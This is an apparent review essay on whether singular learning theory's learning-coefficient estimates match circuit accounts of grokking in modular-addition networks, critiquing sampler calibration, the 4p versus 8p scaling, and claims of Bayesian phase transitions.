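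McCracken and colleagues suggested in 2025 that approximate cosets might describe networks trained on any group. They studied only modular addition and relied on the earlier work for permutations, so groups between these two cases remain untested. Even for permutations of five objects, the best explanation had left about half of the networks unexplained.

### Choosing a circuit account to compare with SLT

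The evidence that modular-addition networks often rely on a few frequencies is much stronger than the evidence for any one account of how they combine them. SLT, however, needs a more detailed description. The local learning coefficient depends on which changes to the weights affect the loss, so predicting it from a circuit requires knowing how many frequencies the network uses, how many neurons serve each one, and how their phases are related. The labels "Clock" and "Fourier algorithm" leave most of these details unspecified. The account by He and colleagues is more suitable because it describes individual neurons, but a prediction based on it would apply to their two-layer networks and might not hold for a transformer.

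A comparison about training needs the part of the circuit work that measures when changes occur. Restricted and excluded loss date the growth of the circuit, and weight norms help date the cleanup. In the 2023 network, a change in the estimated learning coefficient at epoch 10,000 would match the timing of the cleanup but come too late for the start of circuit formation. None of these measures explains why training arrives at Fourier waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes that question as not yet fully answered and points out that even the analysis by He and colleagues assumes from the outset that Fourier waves are the right way to describe the weights.

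## Learning coefficients of fully trained modular-addition networks

In *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated the learning coefficients of networks that had learned modular addition and compared the estimates with a count of what such a network has to store. They did this work at a hackathon in Melbourne on 7 and 8 October 2023.

Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks turn each number into an embedding, combine the two embeddings in one hidden layer and output a score for every possible answer. In the example settings published with their code, *DevInterp / use of SGLD to estimate learning coefficient*, embeddings have 12 or 16 values and the hidden layer has 32 or 48 neurons, which use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. They describe their networks as having about 500 to 8,000 neurons, but that range fits the number of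 weights better. They trained networks of three sizes on addition modulo primes up to 53, and the largest had more than three times as many weights as the smallest. They applied the sampling estimator of Lau and colleagues to the trained weights and averaged five experiments for each prime.

### Linear and quadratic growth

For networks that generalised, the estimated learning coefficients were roughly linear in p, at about 8p. Panickssery and Vaintrob had predicted a minimum of 4p. They left the derivation to a later post, but a simple count gives the same figure. To add with a single frequency, a network needs two coordinates to place each of the p numbers on a circle and two output weights for each of the p possible answers. That makes 4p parameters, plus a number for the step in between that doesn't depend on p.

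For comparison, Panickssery and Vaintrob trained the same kind of network on a random commutative operation, a table of arbitrary answers in which the order of the two inputs doesn't matter. The network can only memorise such a table. The estimated learning coefficients grew roughly quadratically with p. Up to p = 25 they were almost exactly 0.8p², apart from a constant offset, where 0.8 is the share of the table used for training. Because no entry follows from the others, the network has to fix at least one number for each entry it stores, which explains the quadratic growth. Above p = 25 the fit got worse, which Panickssery and Vaintrob attribute to networks too small to memorise so much.

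At p = 25, the two formulas give 200 for generalising and 500 for memorising. At p = 53, they would give 424 and 2,247. The formulas give equal values at p = 10, so the advantage of generalising depends on the size of the table.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, get the same two growth rates from a simple substitute for a network. It has one weight for every pairing of a frequency for a with a frequency for b, and they use half the number of nonzero weights as a proxy for λ. The proxy is p²/2 for memorising, which uses all p² weights, and p/2 for addition, which needs only the p weights whose frequencies match. They stress that the proxy is not the true coefficient of a transformer. Their substitute also receives its inputs already encoded as Fourier waves, so p/2 leaves out the contribution from placing each number on the circle, which accounts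 for half of the 4p.

The formulas make the comparison between generalising and memorising networks look more direct than it is. Panickssery and Vaintrob trust their random-table results only for p from 5 to 25, which overlaps with their range of primes only between 23 and 25. A network trained on a random table also differs from one that has memorised an addition table on its way to grokking. Because the operation is commutative, most answers appear twice. At p = 25, a random 500 of the 625 entries contain only about 308 separate facts, so a count of 500 is right only if the network stores the two orders of a pair separately.

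A memorising model can also have a lower learning coefficient than a generalising one. Lakkapragada reports in a footnote that, on data from a sine wave, a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower estimated LLC than a generalising linear model built on Fourier waves. The ordering evidently has to be checked case by case, although these two models had different architectures, whereas Panickssery and Vaintrob kept the architecture fixed.

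### How far the sampler strays

The match with 0.8p² may have a less interesting cause. The estimator multiplies the average rise in loss by n/log n, so we can divide an estimate by n/log n to see how badly the sampled networks performed.

Panickssery and Vaintrob define their coefficient as an effective number of dimensions, which is 2λ in the usual notation, but the estimator returns λ. They don't make clear whether they doubled its output before comparing it with 4p and 0.8p². If they didn't, the generalising networks are at four times the predicted minimum rather than twice. The table covers both possibilities, assuming they used the standard n/log n and 80% of each addition table.

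| Network | Training sums | Loss from guessing | Rise in loss, if they doubled | Rise in loss, if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random table, p = 25 | 500 | 3.22 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Modular addition, p = 53 | 2,247 | 3.97 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

For the random table, the sampled networks were on average about as bad as uniform guessing, or much worse. The noise had erased what they had memorised. This isn't peculiar to p = 25. With n = 0.8p² training entries, a network that noise has reduced to guessing gives

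2λ̂ = 2n log p / log n

and because log n is nearly 2 log p, this comes to within a few per cent of n at p = 25, and within 8% even at p = 5. So an estimator that had simply destroyed the network would return roughly the number of memorised entries at every size. The quadratic result may therefore reveal little about how the network memorised. It would take a run with much less noise to find out.

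The linear result is more reliable, because at p = 53 a network reduced to guessing would give a doubled estimate of about 2,300, far above the 424 from the formula 8p. But a rise in loss of 0.7 or 1.5 is still large for a network that started near zero. The theoretical λ describes nearly perfect weights, while the sampled networks had become noticeably worse at addition.

Lakkapragada's tests on models with known coefficients help show when such estimates are reliable. One model multiplies a list of 100 numbers by two matrices in turn, and the first matrix reduces the list to r numbers. Its true λ is 100r − 0.5r². The estimates followed 87r − 0.43r², so they were roughly an eighth too low.

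A second test used polynomials with inputs between −1 and 1, or in a narrower range. Here λ should be about half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower, and lower still for narrower ranges. A likely reason is that high powers of a small number are tiny, so the sampler can change their coefficients a lot without raising the loss much, and those coefficients add little to the estimate. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs lets different coefficients produce the same function. That can't be the whole explanation, since two different polynomials never agree on an entire interval, although above degree 499 they can agree on all 500 samples. An estimated LLC reflects only the weights that matter at a given tolerance, and a network may rely on many more to reach its full accuracy.

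### Four circuits or seven

Panickssery and Vaintrob also counted the frequencies in their networks by looking for near-perfect circles in the embeddings. They treated each frequency as a separate circuit that performs the addition. At p = 53, the number of circuits ranged from four to seven across runs, but the estimated coefficients were all within about 10% of each other.

If each circuit needed its own 4p numbers, four circuits would need 848 and seven would need 1,484, or 75% more. The LLC estimates show no sign of this difference and barely depend on the number of key frequencies, which is one of the basic facts about a network in the circuit account.

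They explain this with the geometry of crossing surfaces. Suppose a network contains several circuits, any one of which is enough to solve the task. The weights that solve the task then form several surfaces, and on each surface a different circuit stays intact while the others change. A network with all the circuits lies where the surfaces cross. The loss (w₁w₂)² has this shape, and its λ is ½ both at the crossing and along either axis. λ should therefore equal that of a single circuit, however many the network has.

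But one circuit would give 4p, and they measured 8p. They suggest that good performance may take at least two circuits, and they write down an idealised loss for a network that needs any k of its c circuits. They then state that λ at the crossing still equals its value along each surface. This is true for k = 1 but fails for k = 2. Take three circuits with one weight each, where a weight of zero means that the circuit is intact and any two intact circuits are enough:

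w₁²w₂² + w₁²w₃² + w₂²w₃²

Along one of the axes, away from the origin, the other two weights must stay near zero, so λ = 1. Around the origin, the loss is below about ε whenever all three weights are smaller than ε^(1/4). That region's volume is proportional to ε^(3/4), so λ is at most 3/4, and a full calculation gives exactly 3/4.

For circuits that cost 4p each, the same calculation gives an effective dimension of 4p · c/(c − k + 1). At p = 53:

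| Circuits needed | Four present | Seven present |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 212 | 212 |
| Any two | 283 | 247 |
| Any three | 424 | 297 |
| All of them | 848 | 1,484 |

So a need for two circuits doesn't explain the 8p, which would be 424. With that requirement, though, adding three spare circuits lowers the coefficient by only 13%. The geometric explanation can therefore still explain why the number of circuits hardly matters, although it gives the wrong absolute value.

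Whether spare circuits are dispensable depends on how much loss one tolerates. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, so none of them was dispensable near the minimum. Panickssery and Vaintrob acknowledge this difficulty, noting that a network with several circuits has a much lower loss than one would expect from its individual circuits. But their sampler let the loss rise by an average of 0.7 or more, enough that a network may well be able to lose a circuit or two.

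They expected the result to hold only in a "goldilocks" range of weight decay. Under strong weight decay, the circuits would be small and the coefficient should scale with their number. Under weak weight decay, the circuits would be large and the estimate would become degenerate. Reducing the sampler's noise would be a simpler test. Every circuit should then contribute to the estimate, so the estimates for networks with four and seven circuits should move apart. If they did, the circuit account would have correctly predicted a change in the estimated LLC. If they stayed together even at very low noise, one of the two accounts would be wrong about what these networks depend on.

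The existing evidence is thin. Panickssery and Vaintrob trained for relatively few steps, and their networks converged less well for primes above 50, including the one used for this result. One reader asked how much of the degeneracy came from dead neurons, which hardly ever activate. Weights attached to a dead neuron can change with little effect on the loss, so a network with many dead neurons could have a low coefficient whatever circuits the rest of it uses.

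### Clock and pizza

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the LLC distinguishes clock circuits from pizza circuits. Code by Panickssery and Vaintrob could classify the circuits for such a test. It takes a strong frequency k in the embedding and checks the activations just before the output layer, which contain a strong wave of frequency 2k in a pizza but only one of frequency k in a clock. Panickssery and Vaintrob planned a separate post on this method but did not report coefficients for the two types.

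*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* explains that two models with different learning coefficients must differ, while two with the same coefficient may or may not. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm with equivalent representations. Comparing their learning coefficients could show that the two differ, but equal coefficients would fit this view without confirming it.

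If the networks have different architectures, a difference in their coefficients may also not reflect a difference in their circuits. Zhong and colleagues found pizza circuits mainly in networks with constant attention and clock circuits mainly in networks with ordinary attention. With constant attention, the weights that normally determine where a head attends have no effect on the output, so any that remain in the model don't contribute to λ. With ordinary attention, those weights can affect the output, which could raise λ even if both networks added numbers in the same way. A fair test would compare networks that share an architecture but learned different circuits from different random seeds.

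### A formula for quadratic networks

Cullen and colleagues instead derived λ analytically, for a network simple enough to allow it. The network has no embedding, and its input is a list of 2p zeros and ones, with one 1 marking a and another marking b. Each of its K hidden neurons squares a weighted sum of the input, and each of the p outputs is a weighted sum of these squares. Training minimises the squared difference between the outputs and the one-hot encoding of the correct answer.

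Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights. Multiplying its input weights by some factor α and dividing its output weights by α² changes nothing, so one of the 3p numbers is redundant. If there are no other redundancies, within or between neurons, the loss fixes K(3p − 1) numbers, and

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

Cullen and colleagues prove this assuming the solution is generic, which roughly means that its neurons have no special relation to one another. Adding neurons stops increasing the formula's value once K(3p − 1) exceeds p²(2p + 1), because the network can then already represent every quadratic function of its input.

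A trained network might use fewer distinct neurons than it has. For that case they replace K with an effective number of distinct, nonzero neurons:

λ = K_eff(3p − 1)/2

They tested the main formula by estimating the LLC at the end of training for several values of p and K, but didn't measure K_eff in any trained network. The LLC estimate grew linearly with p at fixed K and in proportion to K at fixed p, even though networks of every width generalised. They conclude that a wide network is not just a narrow one with redundant neurons added.

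The test is weak because much simpler quantities, such as the total number of weights (3pK), are also proportional to p and to K. An estimator that responded mostly to the number of weights it perturbed would also have passed.

### Does the coefficient grow with width?

Panickssery and Vaintrob, by contrast, found that their larger networks had slightly higher estimates, but the increase was less than proportional to size. They expected this, because parameters that add no new solutions shouldn't change the true coefficient. The two studies differ in so many ways that their results don't necessarily conflict.

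| | Panickssery and Vaintrob | Cullen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Learned embedding of 12 or 16 values | No embedding |
| Hidden layer | GELU neurons, 32 or 48 in the examples | Squaring neurons, 1,024 in the main run |
| Training loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Share of the table for training | 80%, or 95% in the examples | 40% |
| Multiplier for the rise in loss | n/log n | 30 |
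| Sampler steps | 3,000 of size 0.001 | 700 of size 0.0001 |

The training loss may explain the difference. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, depends mainly on how far the correct answer's score exceeds the others. Once that margin is large, most changes to the other scores barely affect the loss. Squared error measures how far every output is from an exact target, so more of the weights in an added neuron can affect it.

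The embedding could also matter. A neuron added to Panickssery and Vaintrob's network receives each number only as 12 or 16 values that all the neurons share. A neuron added to the network without an embedding has its own weight for each of the 2p inputs.

The sampler may also be responsible. Both studies used a pull of γ = 5 towards the trained weights, which in the standard form of the algorithm takes about 2/(step size × γ) steps to balance the noise. That is 400 steps with Panickssery and Vaintrob's example settings, well within their 3,000. With Cullen and colleagues' settings it is 4,000 steps, but their chains ran for only 700, including the 100 they discarded. These chains would not have settled in directions where the loss curves only weakly. The estimate would then depend on how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and it could keep growing as neurons are added.

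Cullen and colleagues found that varying the pull and the step size for a single trained model changed the estimates by orders of magnitude. They therefore kept the settings fixed in all their comparisons and interpreted only how the estimates scale. This makes sense for comparing networks of the same size, but fixed settings don't guarantee that the sampler works equally well at every width.

A direct check would be to train a narrow network, add neurons that do nothing, and see whether the estimated learning coefficient rises as much as it does for a wide network trained from scratch. Running both samplers on the same networks would also help.

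### The comparison at p = 53

Cullen and colleagues explain grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising solution with a lower λ. They derive a formula for λ in each solution, so we can check whether λ is lower for the generalising one. Their main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024.

For the memorising solution, they assume that training fits the output weights quickly while the random input weights barely move. With the input weights frozen, the outputs are linear in the remaining weights, and

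λ = ½ p · min(l, K)

where l is the number of independent patterns that squaring neurons can produce over the table. They bound this between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. In fact the upper bound is exact here. Sums of squared responses can reproduce any table of p² = 2,809 entries, so l is 2,809, which is larger than K.

| Solution | Formula | λ at p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,783 |
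| Memorising, upper bound | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Generalising, generic | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

The generalising value is about three times the higher memorising value, so the formulas predict a rise in the learning coefficient. The generalising value would fall below 27,136 only if the network used fewer than 344 effective neurons, about a third of those it has, and below 2,783 only if it used 35 or fewer.

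The problem arises partly because the formulas cover different weights. Only the 54,272 output weights vary in the memorising formula, while all 162,816 weights vary in the generalising formula. Freezing weights removes directions in which the loss could rise, which makes the memorising solution look simpler than it would in the full network.

The generalising value is also too high for this task. The training set contains about 1,123 sums with 53 outputs each, or roughly 59,500 target values. By the same method of counting, these can fix at most 59,500 combinations of weights, which limits λ to about 29,800. Even the complete table has only 148,877 target values, fewer than the 161,792 numbers that the formula treats as fixed. The formula implicitly assumes that the inputs can distinguish any two different quadratic functions, but inputs with exactly one entry switched on for each number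 can't. For example, adding a constant to all of a neuron's weights for a and subtracting it from all its weights for b leaves every output unchanged, but the formula counts this as a change to the function.

By this count, a memorising solution with all its weights free would have a λ between about 27,100 and 29,800 on the training data, and a generic generalising solution would also have a λ of at most 29,800. The large fall in λ must therefore come from the generalising solution not being generic.

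Having fewer effective neurons is one way for a network to have a lower learning coefficient λ, but it lowers λ less than the reduced formula implies. A neuron contributes its output weights v times the square of a weighted sum with input weights w. If v and w are all zero, the loss grows like |v|²|w|⁴ as they move away from zero. That alone gives a λ of about p/2, or 26, compared with 79 for a working neuron. In a network with 343 working neurons and 681 idle ones, the idle neurons could add up to about 18,000 to λ, which would cancel about a third of the reduction the formula implies.

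The paper's appendices don't resolve this. They include no memorising formula in which the input weights can move, and no estimate of how many effective neurons a trained network has. Cullen and colleagues call the late formula a "generic reference value" and warn that real solutions may violate its assumptions and have a lower λ. They also treat their estimates as meaningful only up to an unknown scale. This is necessary because, with their settings, the estimate is 30 times the average rise in loss. An estimate of 80,900 would require the loss to rise by about 2,700 per training sum, whereas a network that output only zeros would have a loss below 1.

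The Fourier circuit gives a better reason to expect λ to fall. Suppose that each hidden neuron responds to a single frequency w, as the neurons that He and colleagues studied do. Its weighted sum is then a wave in a plus a wave in b. Squaring this sum gives a constant plus a mixture of at most eight functions: the cosine and sine of 2wa, of 2wb, of w(a + b) and of w(a − b). Adding more neurons with the same frequency produces only mixtures of the same eight functions. The training loss removes the constant, so we can ignore it. If we also freeze the input weights, as in the memorising formula, each frequency adds at most 8p/2 = 4p to λ.

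| Input weights, all frozen | λ from the output weights |
|---|---|
| Random, as in the memorising formula | 27,136 |
| Waves of all 26 frequencies | at most 5,512 |
| Waves of five frequencies | at most 1,060 |

This comparison treats both solutions the same way and gives a large drop. The row with all 26 frequencies may be the relevant one, since McCracken and colleagues found that one-layer networks without trainable embeddings tend to learn every frequency. The drop occurs whenever many neurons share a frequency, even if the neurons are numerous and active. The generic formula assumes no such relation between neurons.

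But this count doesn't grow with width once each frequency has enough neurons, so it can't explain why the final estimate was proportional to K. It also covers only the output weights. When the input weights can also vary, a small change to one neuron's input weights can create a new function that the output weights have to suppress, and counting no longer gives the amount that such changes add to λ. Calculating that amount for an exact Fourier solution would give the circuit account a definite prediction for λ, which could then be tested on the same network with a better-calibrated sampler.

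## The learning coefficient during a grokking run

To find out when a network became simpler in SLT's sense, researchers save the weights at intervals during training, start the sampler from each checkpoint and plot the estimated LLC over the run. They have done this for modular addition in at least three experiments. Each time, they estimated the LLC using only the training sums and reported that the estimate followed the loss on sums the network had never seen.

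### Curves from early checkpoints

Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated the LLC at 25 checkpoints of networks trained modulo 53. Most checkpoints are not minima, so an ordinary sampler moves towards lower loss and gives an estimate that is too low or even negative. To limit this, they let the sampler move only at right angles to the checkpoint's gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. On Cai's tilted plane this removes the error completely, because the loss is constant in every permitted direction. On a real loss surface it guarantees only that the checkpoint is a critical point within the permitted directions, which need not be a minimum. If the loss is x − y², for example, the gradient at the origin points along x, so the sampler can move only along y, and the loss falls in both directions.

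Panickssery and Vaintrob call learning coefficient estimates made during training an "ad hoc generalization" that does not correspond to an exact theoretical value. These estimates depended much more on the sampler's settings than estimates at the end of training did, but with fixed settings the curves looked similar from run to run.

They reported that the LLC estimates detect the move from memorising to generalising, but one reader couldn't see this in the plot. The test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply. The estimated LLC only began to climb more steeply over the same stretch, and the reader thought the falling training loss could explain that.

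The estimator's design supports this objection. The estimate is a multiple of how much the loss rises when noise disturbs the weights. An untrained network already does about as badly as guessing, so noise that reduces it to guessing does not raise the loss. Once the network fits its training sums, the same noise raises the loss from near zero to log 53, or 3.97. With the standard multiplier for 2,247 training sums, this adds more than 1,100 to the estimate. We should therefore expect the estimate to rise while the training loss falls, whether the network is memorising or generalising. A fall in the estimate after the training loss has levelled off is better evidence that the network has changed its solution.

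These networks may have had almost no such period. *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a discussion between Kaarel and Dmitry Vaintrob, covers experiments that Vaintrob had done with Panickssery. Vaintrob says that in most of the architectures they tried, performance on unseen sums improved rapidly long before the network got half of its training sums right. He calls any such sudden improvement grokking, while Kaarel, like Power and colleagues, uses the word only for improvement that comes long after the network has fitted its training data.

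Stan van Wingerden, one of the founders of developmental interpretability, repeated the measurement with a public software package and published the code. The estimated LLC again closely tracked the test loss. Van Wingerden expected this in part because Watanabe showed that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n, where n is the number of samples, so a lower λ should mean better generalisation. But it also surprised him, because gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, more training steps are not more samples, and test loss is not quite the error in Watanabe's theorem. Readers of the replication found that the size of the weights follows almost the same curve.

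The formula λ/n also can't explain the high test loss of a memorising network, because it applies to a learner whose best weights are right for all data. A network that stores one number for each training sum has λ = n/2, so the formula gives an error of 0.5 at any modulus. At p = 53, guessing on unseen sums gives a loss of 3.97, and a network that is confidently wrong has a higher loss. The memorising network's loss is high because its answers to unseen sums are wrong, and that part of the error doesn't shrink with λ/n. The LLC and the test loss can still fall together in grokking, because the same change of solution affects both.

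### A peak during the plateau

The clearest curves come from Cullen and colleagues, who averaged 100 random seeds of their quadratic network with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once, while accuracy on the held-out sums stayed poor for a long time. The estimated LLC rose to a peak during this delay, then fell while held-out accuracy climbed sharply and training accuracy hardly changed. The same pattern appeared when they varied the modulus, the width, the learning rate and the weight decay.

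The network was already getting the training sums right when the estimated λ fell, so a growing ability to fit them can't explain the fall, though it may explain much of the earlier rise. The claim that λ is lower after grokking in this network also depends on these estimates, because the formulas for the memorising and generalising solutions don't by themselves imply a fall.

Cullen and colleagues also examined the height of the LLC peak. They define grokking severity as the gap between training and held-out accuracy, averaged over the run, for runs that end with at least 95% held-out accuracy. A network scores about 0.3 if it fits its training sums immediately but stays near zero accuracy on the held-out sums for the first 30% of the run. Higher learning rates gave lower severity and a lower LLC peak. They suggest that larger steps keep training away from regions with a high LLC, but stress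 that this is an interpretation.

Faster training can explain part of the result. Larger steps let a run follow the same path in fewer epochs, which lowers the severity score. Speed alone wouldn't change the true peak, but it could lower the recorded one, because checkpoints were 100 epochs apart and a faster run is more likely to pass its highest point between them.

### Degeneracy and curvature

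Researchers have traditionally measured the sharpness of a minimum by its curvature, using the Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The trace of H adds up the curvature in every weight direction. For the loss w², the trace is 2. Cullen and colleagues estimated the trace at each checkpoint by drawing 100 random vectors v and averaging vᵀHv, which avoids forming the whole matrix.

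The Hessian trace and λ measure different things. The losses w² and 9w² both have λ = 1/2, but their traces are 2 and 18. The loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4 and a trace of zero at its minimum.

In the grokking runs, the LLC and the trace both peaked before held-out accuracy rose, and they stayed close together until the network had generalised. Once training and held-out accuracy had levelled off, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues think that weight decay was still simplifying the network while the loss became steeper in the directions that mattered.

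The close agreement before that point may come from the sampler. Take a direction with curvature h, so that the loss along it is ½hw². Its true contribution to λ is 1/2. With their multiplier of 30 and pull of 5, a sampler that has had time to settle returns

½ · 30h / (30h + 5)

A steep direction contributes close to 1/2 to the estimated LLC, while a direction whose curvature h is well below 1/6 contributes about 3h. If most directions are that flat, the estimate is roughly three times the Hessian trace, so the two curves must have the same shape. The sampling chains were too short to settle in the flattest directions, which makes the factor smaller than 3 but leaves the estimate proportional to the trace. Most directions probably are that flat, because the estimate is only 30 times the rise in loss, and tens of thousands of directions contributing 1/2 each would require an enormous rise.

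An invented example shows how the curves can then part.

| Directions that affect the loss | Curvature of each | Hessian trace | Estimated LLC | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 18.8 | 50 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 4.6 | 5 |

When the curvature is concentrated in fewer, steeper directions, the trace rises and the estimated LLC falls. This matches Cullen and colleagues' explanation, and we might also expect it if many neurons came to share a few Fourier waves. So the late divergence, more than the earlier agreement, is evidence that the estimated LLC measures something other than average curvature.

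### Circuit formation or cleanup?

In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the circuit began to form at about epoch 1,400, but test loss stayed flat until cleanup, the removal of what the network had memorised, started at about epoch 9,400. A fall in the LLC that began near epoch 1,400 would reflect the growth of the circuit, while one that began only after epoch 9,400 would reflect cleanup.

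The curves from the quadratic network aren't enough to settle this. The LLC peaked before held-out accuracy rose, which fits either the end of circuit formation or the start of cleanup, and nobody has located those stages in that network. No published study appears to have computed the LLC alongside restricted or excluded loss on the same checkpoints.

The nearest comparison is *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), which compared restricted loss with other progress measures but did not include the LLC. The task was also different: deciding whether two numbers are both even or both odd. The researchers changed the weight decay for 500 epochs at many points in training and recorded how far each change shifted the moment of generalisation. The shifts became orderly, with larger changes producing larger shifts, while restricted loss still showed little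 sign of progress. Restricted loss may therefore miss early changes too, at least on that task.

The LLC would be especially useful if it did change with the growth of the circuit. Barez and colleagues trace typical progress measures back to an analysis of the finished mechanism. An LLC estimate needs only the weights and the training data, so it could help detect a change in a network whose final circuit nobody has worked out.

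The circuit account's prediction for the LLC depends on the loss function used in training. Suppose a network trained modulo 113 with cross-entropy has memorised its training sums, so that the right answer's logit leads every wrong one by 10, and a disturbance to the memorising weights halves that lead. The loss rises from 0.005 to 0.56. Later the circuit adds another 10 to the lead. The same disturbance now reduces the lead from 20 to 15, and the loss rises by only 0.00003. The sampler could then move the memorising weights with almost no increase in loss, although weight decay has not yet removed any of them. With cross-entropy, the LLC should therefore begin to fall during circuit formation, once the circuit can solve the training sums without the memorising weights.

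Cullen and colleagues used squared error, which gives every output an exact target. If the memorising weights still contribute to the outputs, changing them moves the outputs off target, however good the circuit has become. The LLC should fall only as those contributions disappear or the neurons behind them become part of the circuit. In Cullen and colleagues' account of training, the hidden neurons are nearly random while the network memorises and develop useful features later. If so, the neurons that memorised would also form the circuit, and circuit formation and cleanup might not be separate stages.

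*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* tracked another measure of simplicity, the effective rank of the weights, which is roughly the number of dimensions they use. In the 29 transformers that generalised, the effective rank of the neurons' input weights fell by about 60% between step 4,000 and the end of training. In seven runs that memorised the training set and never generalised, it fell by 15–23%. The fall was also faster in the networks that generalised, peaking at about 10.4 units per 1,000 steps, compared with 2.1 to 4.6 in the others. If the LLC behaves like effective rank, it should fall further and faster in runs that grok than in runs that only memorise. That assumption is quite uncertain, though, because low-rank weights can still require many numbers to be set precisely.

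The seven failed runs would also be a good control for the LLC. If the LLC estimate fell just as far in networks that never generalised, its resemblance to test loss in the other runs would be only weak evidence that it tracks generalisation.

The comparison doesn't require new training runs, because 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* provides all the checkpoints, saved every 100 epochs, from two runs of a one-layer transformer. The smaller run, with p = 53, passed 99% training accuracy at epoch 93 and 90% test accuracy at epoch 1,637, with 16 checkpoints in between. The larger run has 400 checkpoints and uses p = 113 with 30% of the addition table for training, like the transformer whose stages Nanda and colleagues dated. Estimating the LLC at several noise levels would show whether when it falls depends on how much loss the sampler allows, as the cross-entropy example suggests it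 should.

### Opposite directions in the two models

In the autoencoder, every observed transition lowered the loss and raised the estimated LLC. In the grokking runs, the LLC fell while the training loss stayed near zero. Both changes can lower the free energy, which is approximately nL + λ log n. In the autoencoder, the decrease in nL can outweigh the increase in λ log n, while in the grokking runs a lower λ can reduce the free energy without a drop in the loss.

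The table uses the exact values for the polygons. For modular addition, it takes the growth rates that Panickssery and Vaintrob reported, 0.8p² for memorising and 8p for generalising, as values of 2λ. Both rates are rough, and the memorising rate was extrapolated from smaller tables.

| Change of solution | Change in training loss | Change in λ | Sample sizes at which free energy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
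| Pentagon to hexagon | −0.0206 | +1.5 | above about 445, ignoring constants |
| Memorising to generalising, p = 53 | about 0 | −912 | all |

During a grokking run, the estimated LLC seems to rise and then fall. It rises while the network first fits its training sums and the loss drops, as in the autoencoder, and falls only later, when the loss can drop little further. Both the rise and the fall are therefore compatible with one theory of which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers.

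This flexibility also makes the formula easy to satisfy, because a move that lowers either the loss or λ can fit it. Only a move that raises the free energy would contradict it, for example one that greatly increases λ while only slightly reducing the loss. The autoencoder made such a move when its pentagon acquired a positive spare bias with only 1,000 training inputs. Nobody has reported a comparable calculation for each stage of a grokking run, and the uncertain scale of the estimates would make it difficult.

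### Is there a Bayesian transition behind grokking?

Under the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis of Chen and colleagues, every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, so the later solution must have the higher λ. In grokking, the later solution has the lower λ. By the formula, this solution has more of the posterior than the memorising solution at every sample size, so the posterior never moves from the memorising solution to the later one.

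Small differences in training loss are too small to offset the higher free energy of memorising. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* points out that a network can classify every training pair correctly with any cross-entropy below log p, so equal accuracy doesn't mean equal loss. But with the rough values in the table and 2,247 training sums, memorising would need a loss about 3.1 lower per sum to match the free energy of generalising, which is most of the difference between perfect answers and guessing. The omitted constants could create a crossing in principle, but to put it at 100 samples they would have to lower the free energy of memorising by about 4,200 relative to that of generalising.

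In 2023, Murfet nevertheless said that Panickssery and Vaintrob's results provide "evidence for a Bayesian phase transition in that setting". Murfet added in the same reply that, for large enough n, such a transition really only requires the later phase to have the higher learning coefficient. The remark about evidence conflicts with this requirement if it refers to memorising and then generalising on a fixed training set. It makes better sense if it refers to a different pair of solutions or to a growing dataset.

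A network that generalises before it has learned half of its training sums may be moving directly from near-guessing to the generalising solution. In that case, the loss falls by up to 3.97 and λ rises by up to 212, so the hypothesis can hold. At those maximum values, the free energies are equal at about 305 samples. On this reading, the rise in the estimated LLC that the sceptical reader attributed to falling training loss is what a Bayesian transition requires.

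The other possibility is that the memorised dataset grows with n. To memorise n sums, a network has to fix about n numbers, while the generalising solution needs about 8p however many sums there are. At p = 53, memorising requires fewer numbers below 424 sums, or 15% of the table, and generalising requires fewer above that. As data accumulate, a Bayesian learner would therefore switch from memorising to generalising, as networks do in grokking. But each new sum requires different weights and a higher λ, so the memorising solutions do not form a single region of weights. The free energy formula assumes a fixed λ, so 424 is only a rough guide. The switch also depends on the dataset growing, whereas the dataset stays the same throughout a grokking run.

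A more basic difficulty in applying the hypothesis is that SLT defines λ at a minimum of the population loss, which is the average loss over the distribution that produces the data. If that distribution covers the whole addition table, a memorising network is wrong on most of the sums it hasn't seen. It minimises only the training loss and generally isn't at a critical point of the population loss, so it has no λ in the theory's sense. If we instead treat the training sums as the whole distribution, both solutions are minima and can have a λ, but their losses are equal and the generalising solution has the higher posterior probability at every n. With either choice of distribution, the posterior has no transition from memorising to generalising.

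Kaarel suggested to Vaintrob that memorising solutions may not be basins of the loss at all when training uses weight decay, which penalises large weights. Vaintrob, who was using "basin" loosely, replied that each memorised sum could still correspond to a small dip in the loss, even if not a true minimum. If memorising solutions lie only on a long, gentle slope of the loss, grokking isn't a move between critical points, and the hypothesis doesn't cover it.

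A defender of the hypothesis can exclude grokking from its scope in that way, but the hypothesis then no longer applies to one of the best-known sudden changes in training. If we count memorising and generalising as two critical points on the same training loss, and the estimated learning coefficients are in the right order, grokking is a counterexample. The autoencoder results would stand either way, since each of those transitions lowered the loss.

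### Which solution, and when

Cullen and colleagues don't use the hypothesis to explain grokking. They say they use SLT to study the loss for a fixed dataset, "not to identify sample size with training time". They compare learning coefficients only to decide which solution is statistically preferred. They plot the LLC over training but don't use it to derive when the network will move between solutions. Lakkapragada, by contrast, tracks the free energy over training to see whether it can help predict when a model will grok.

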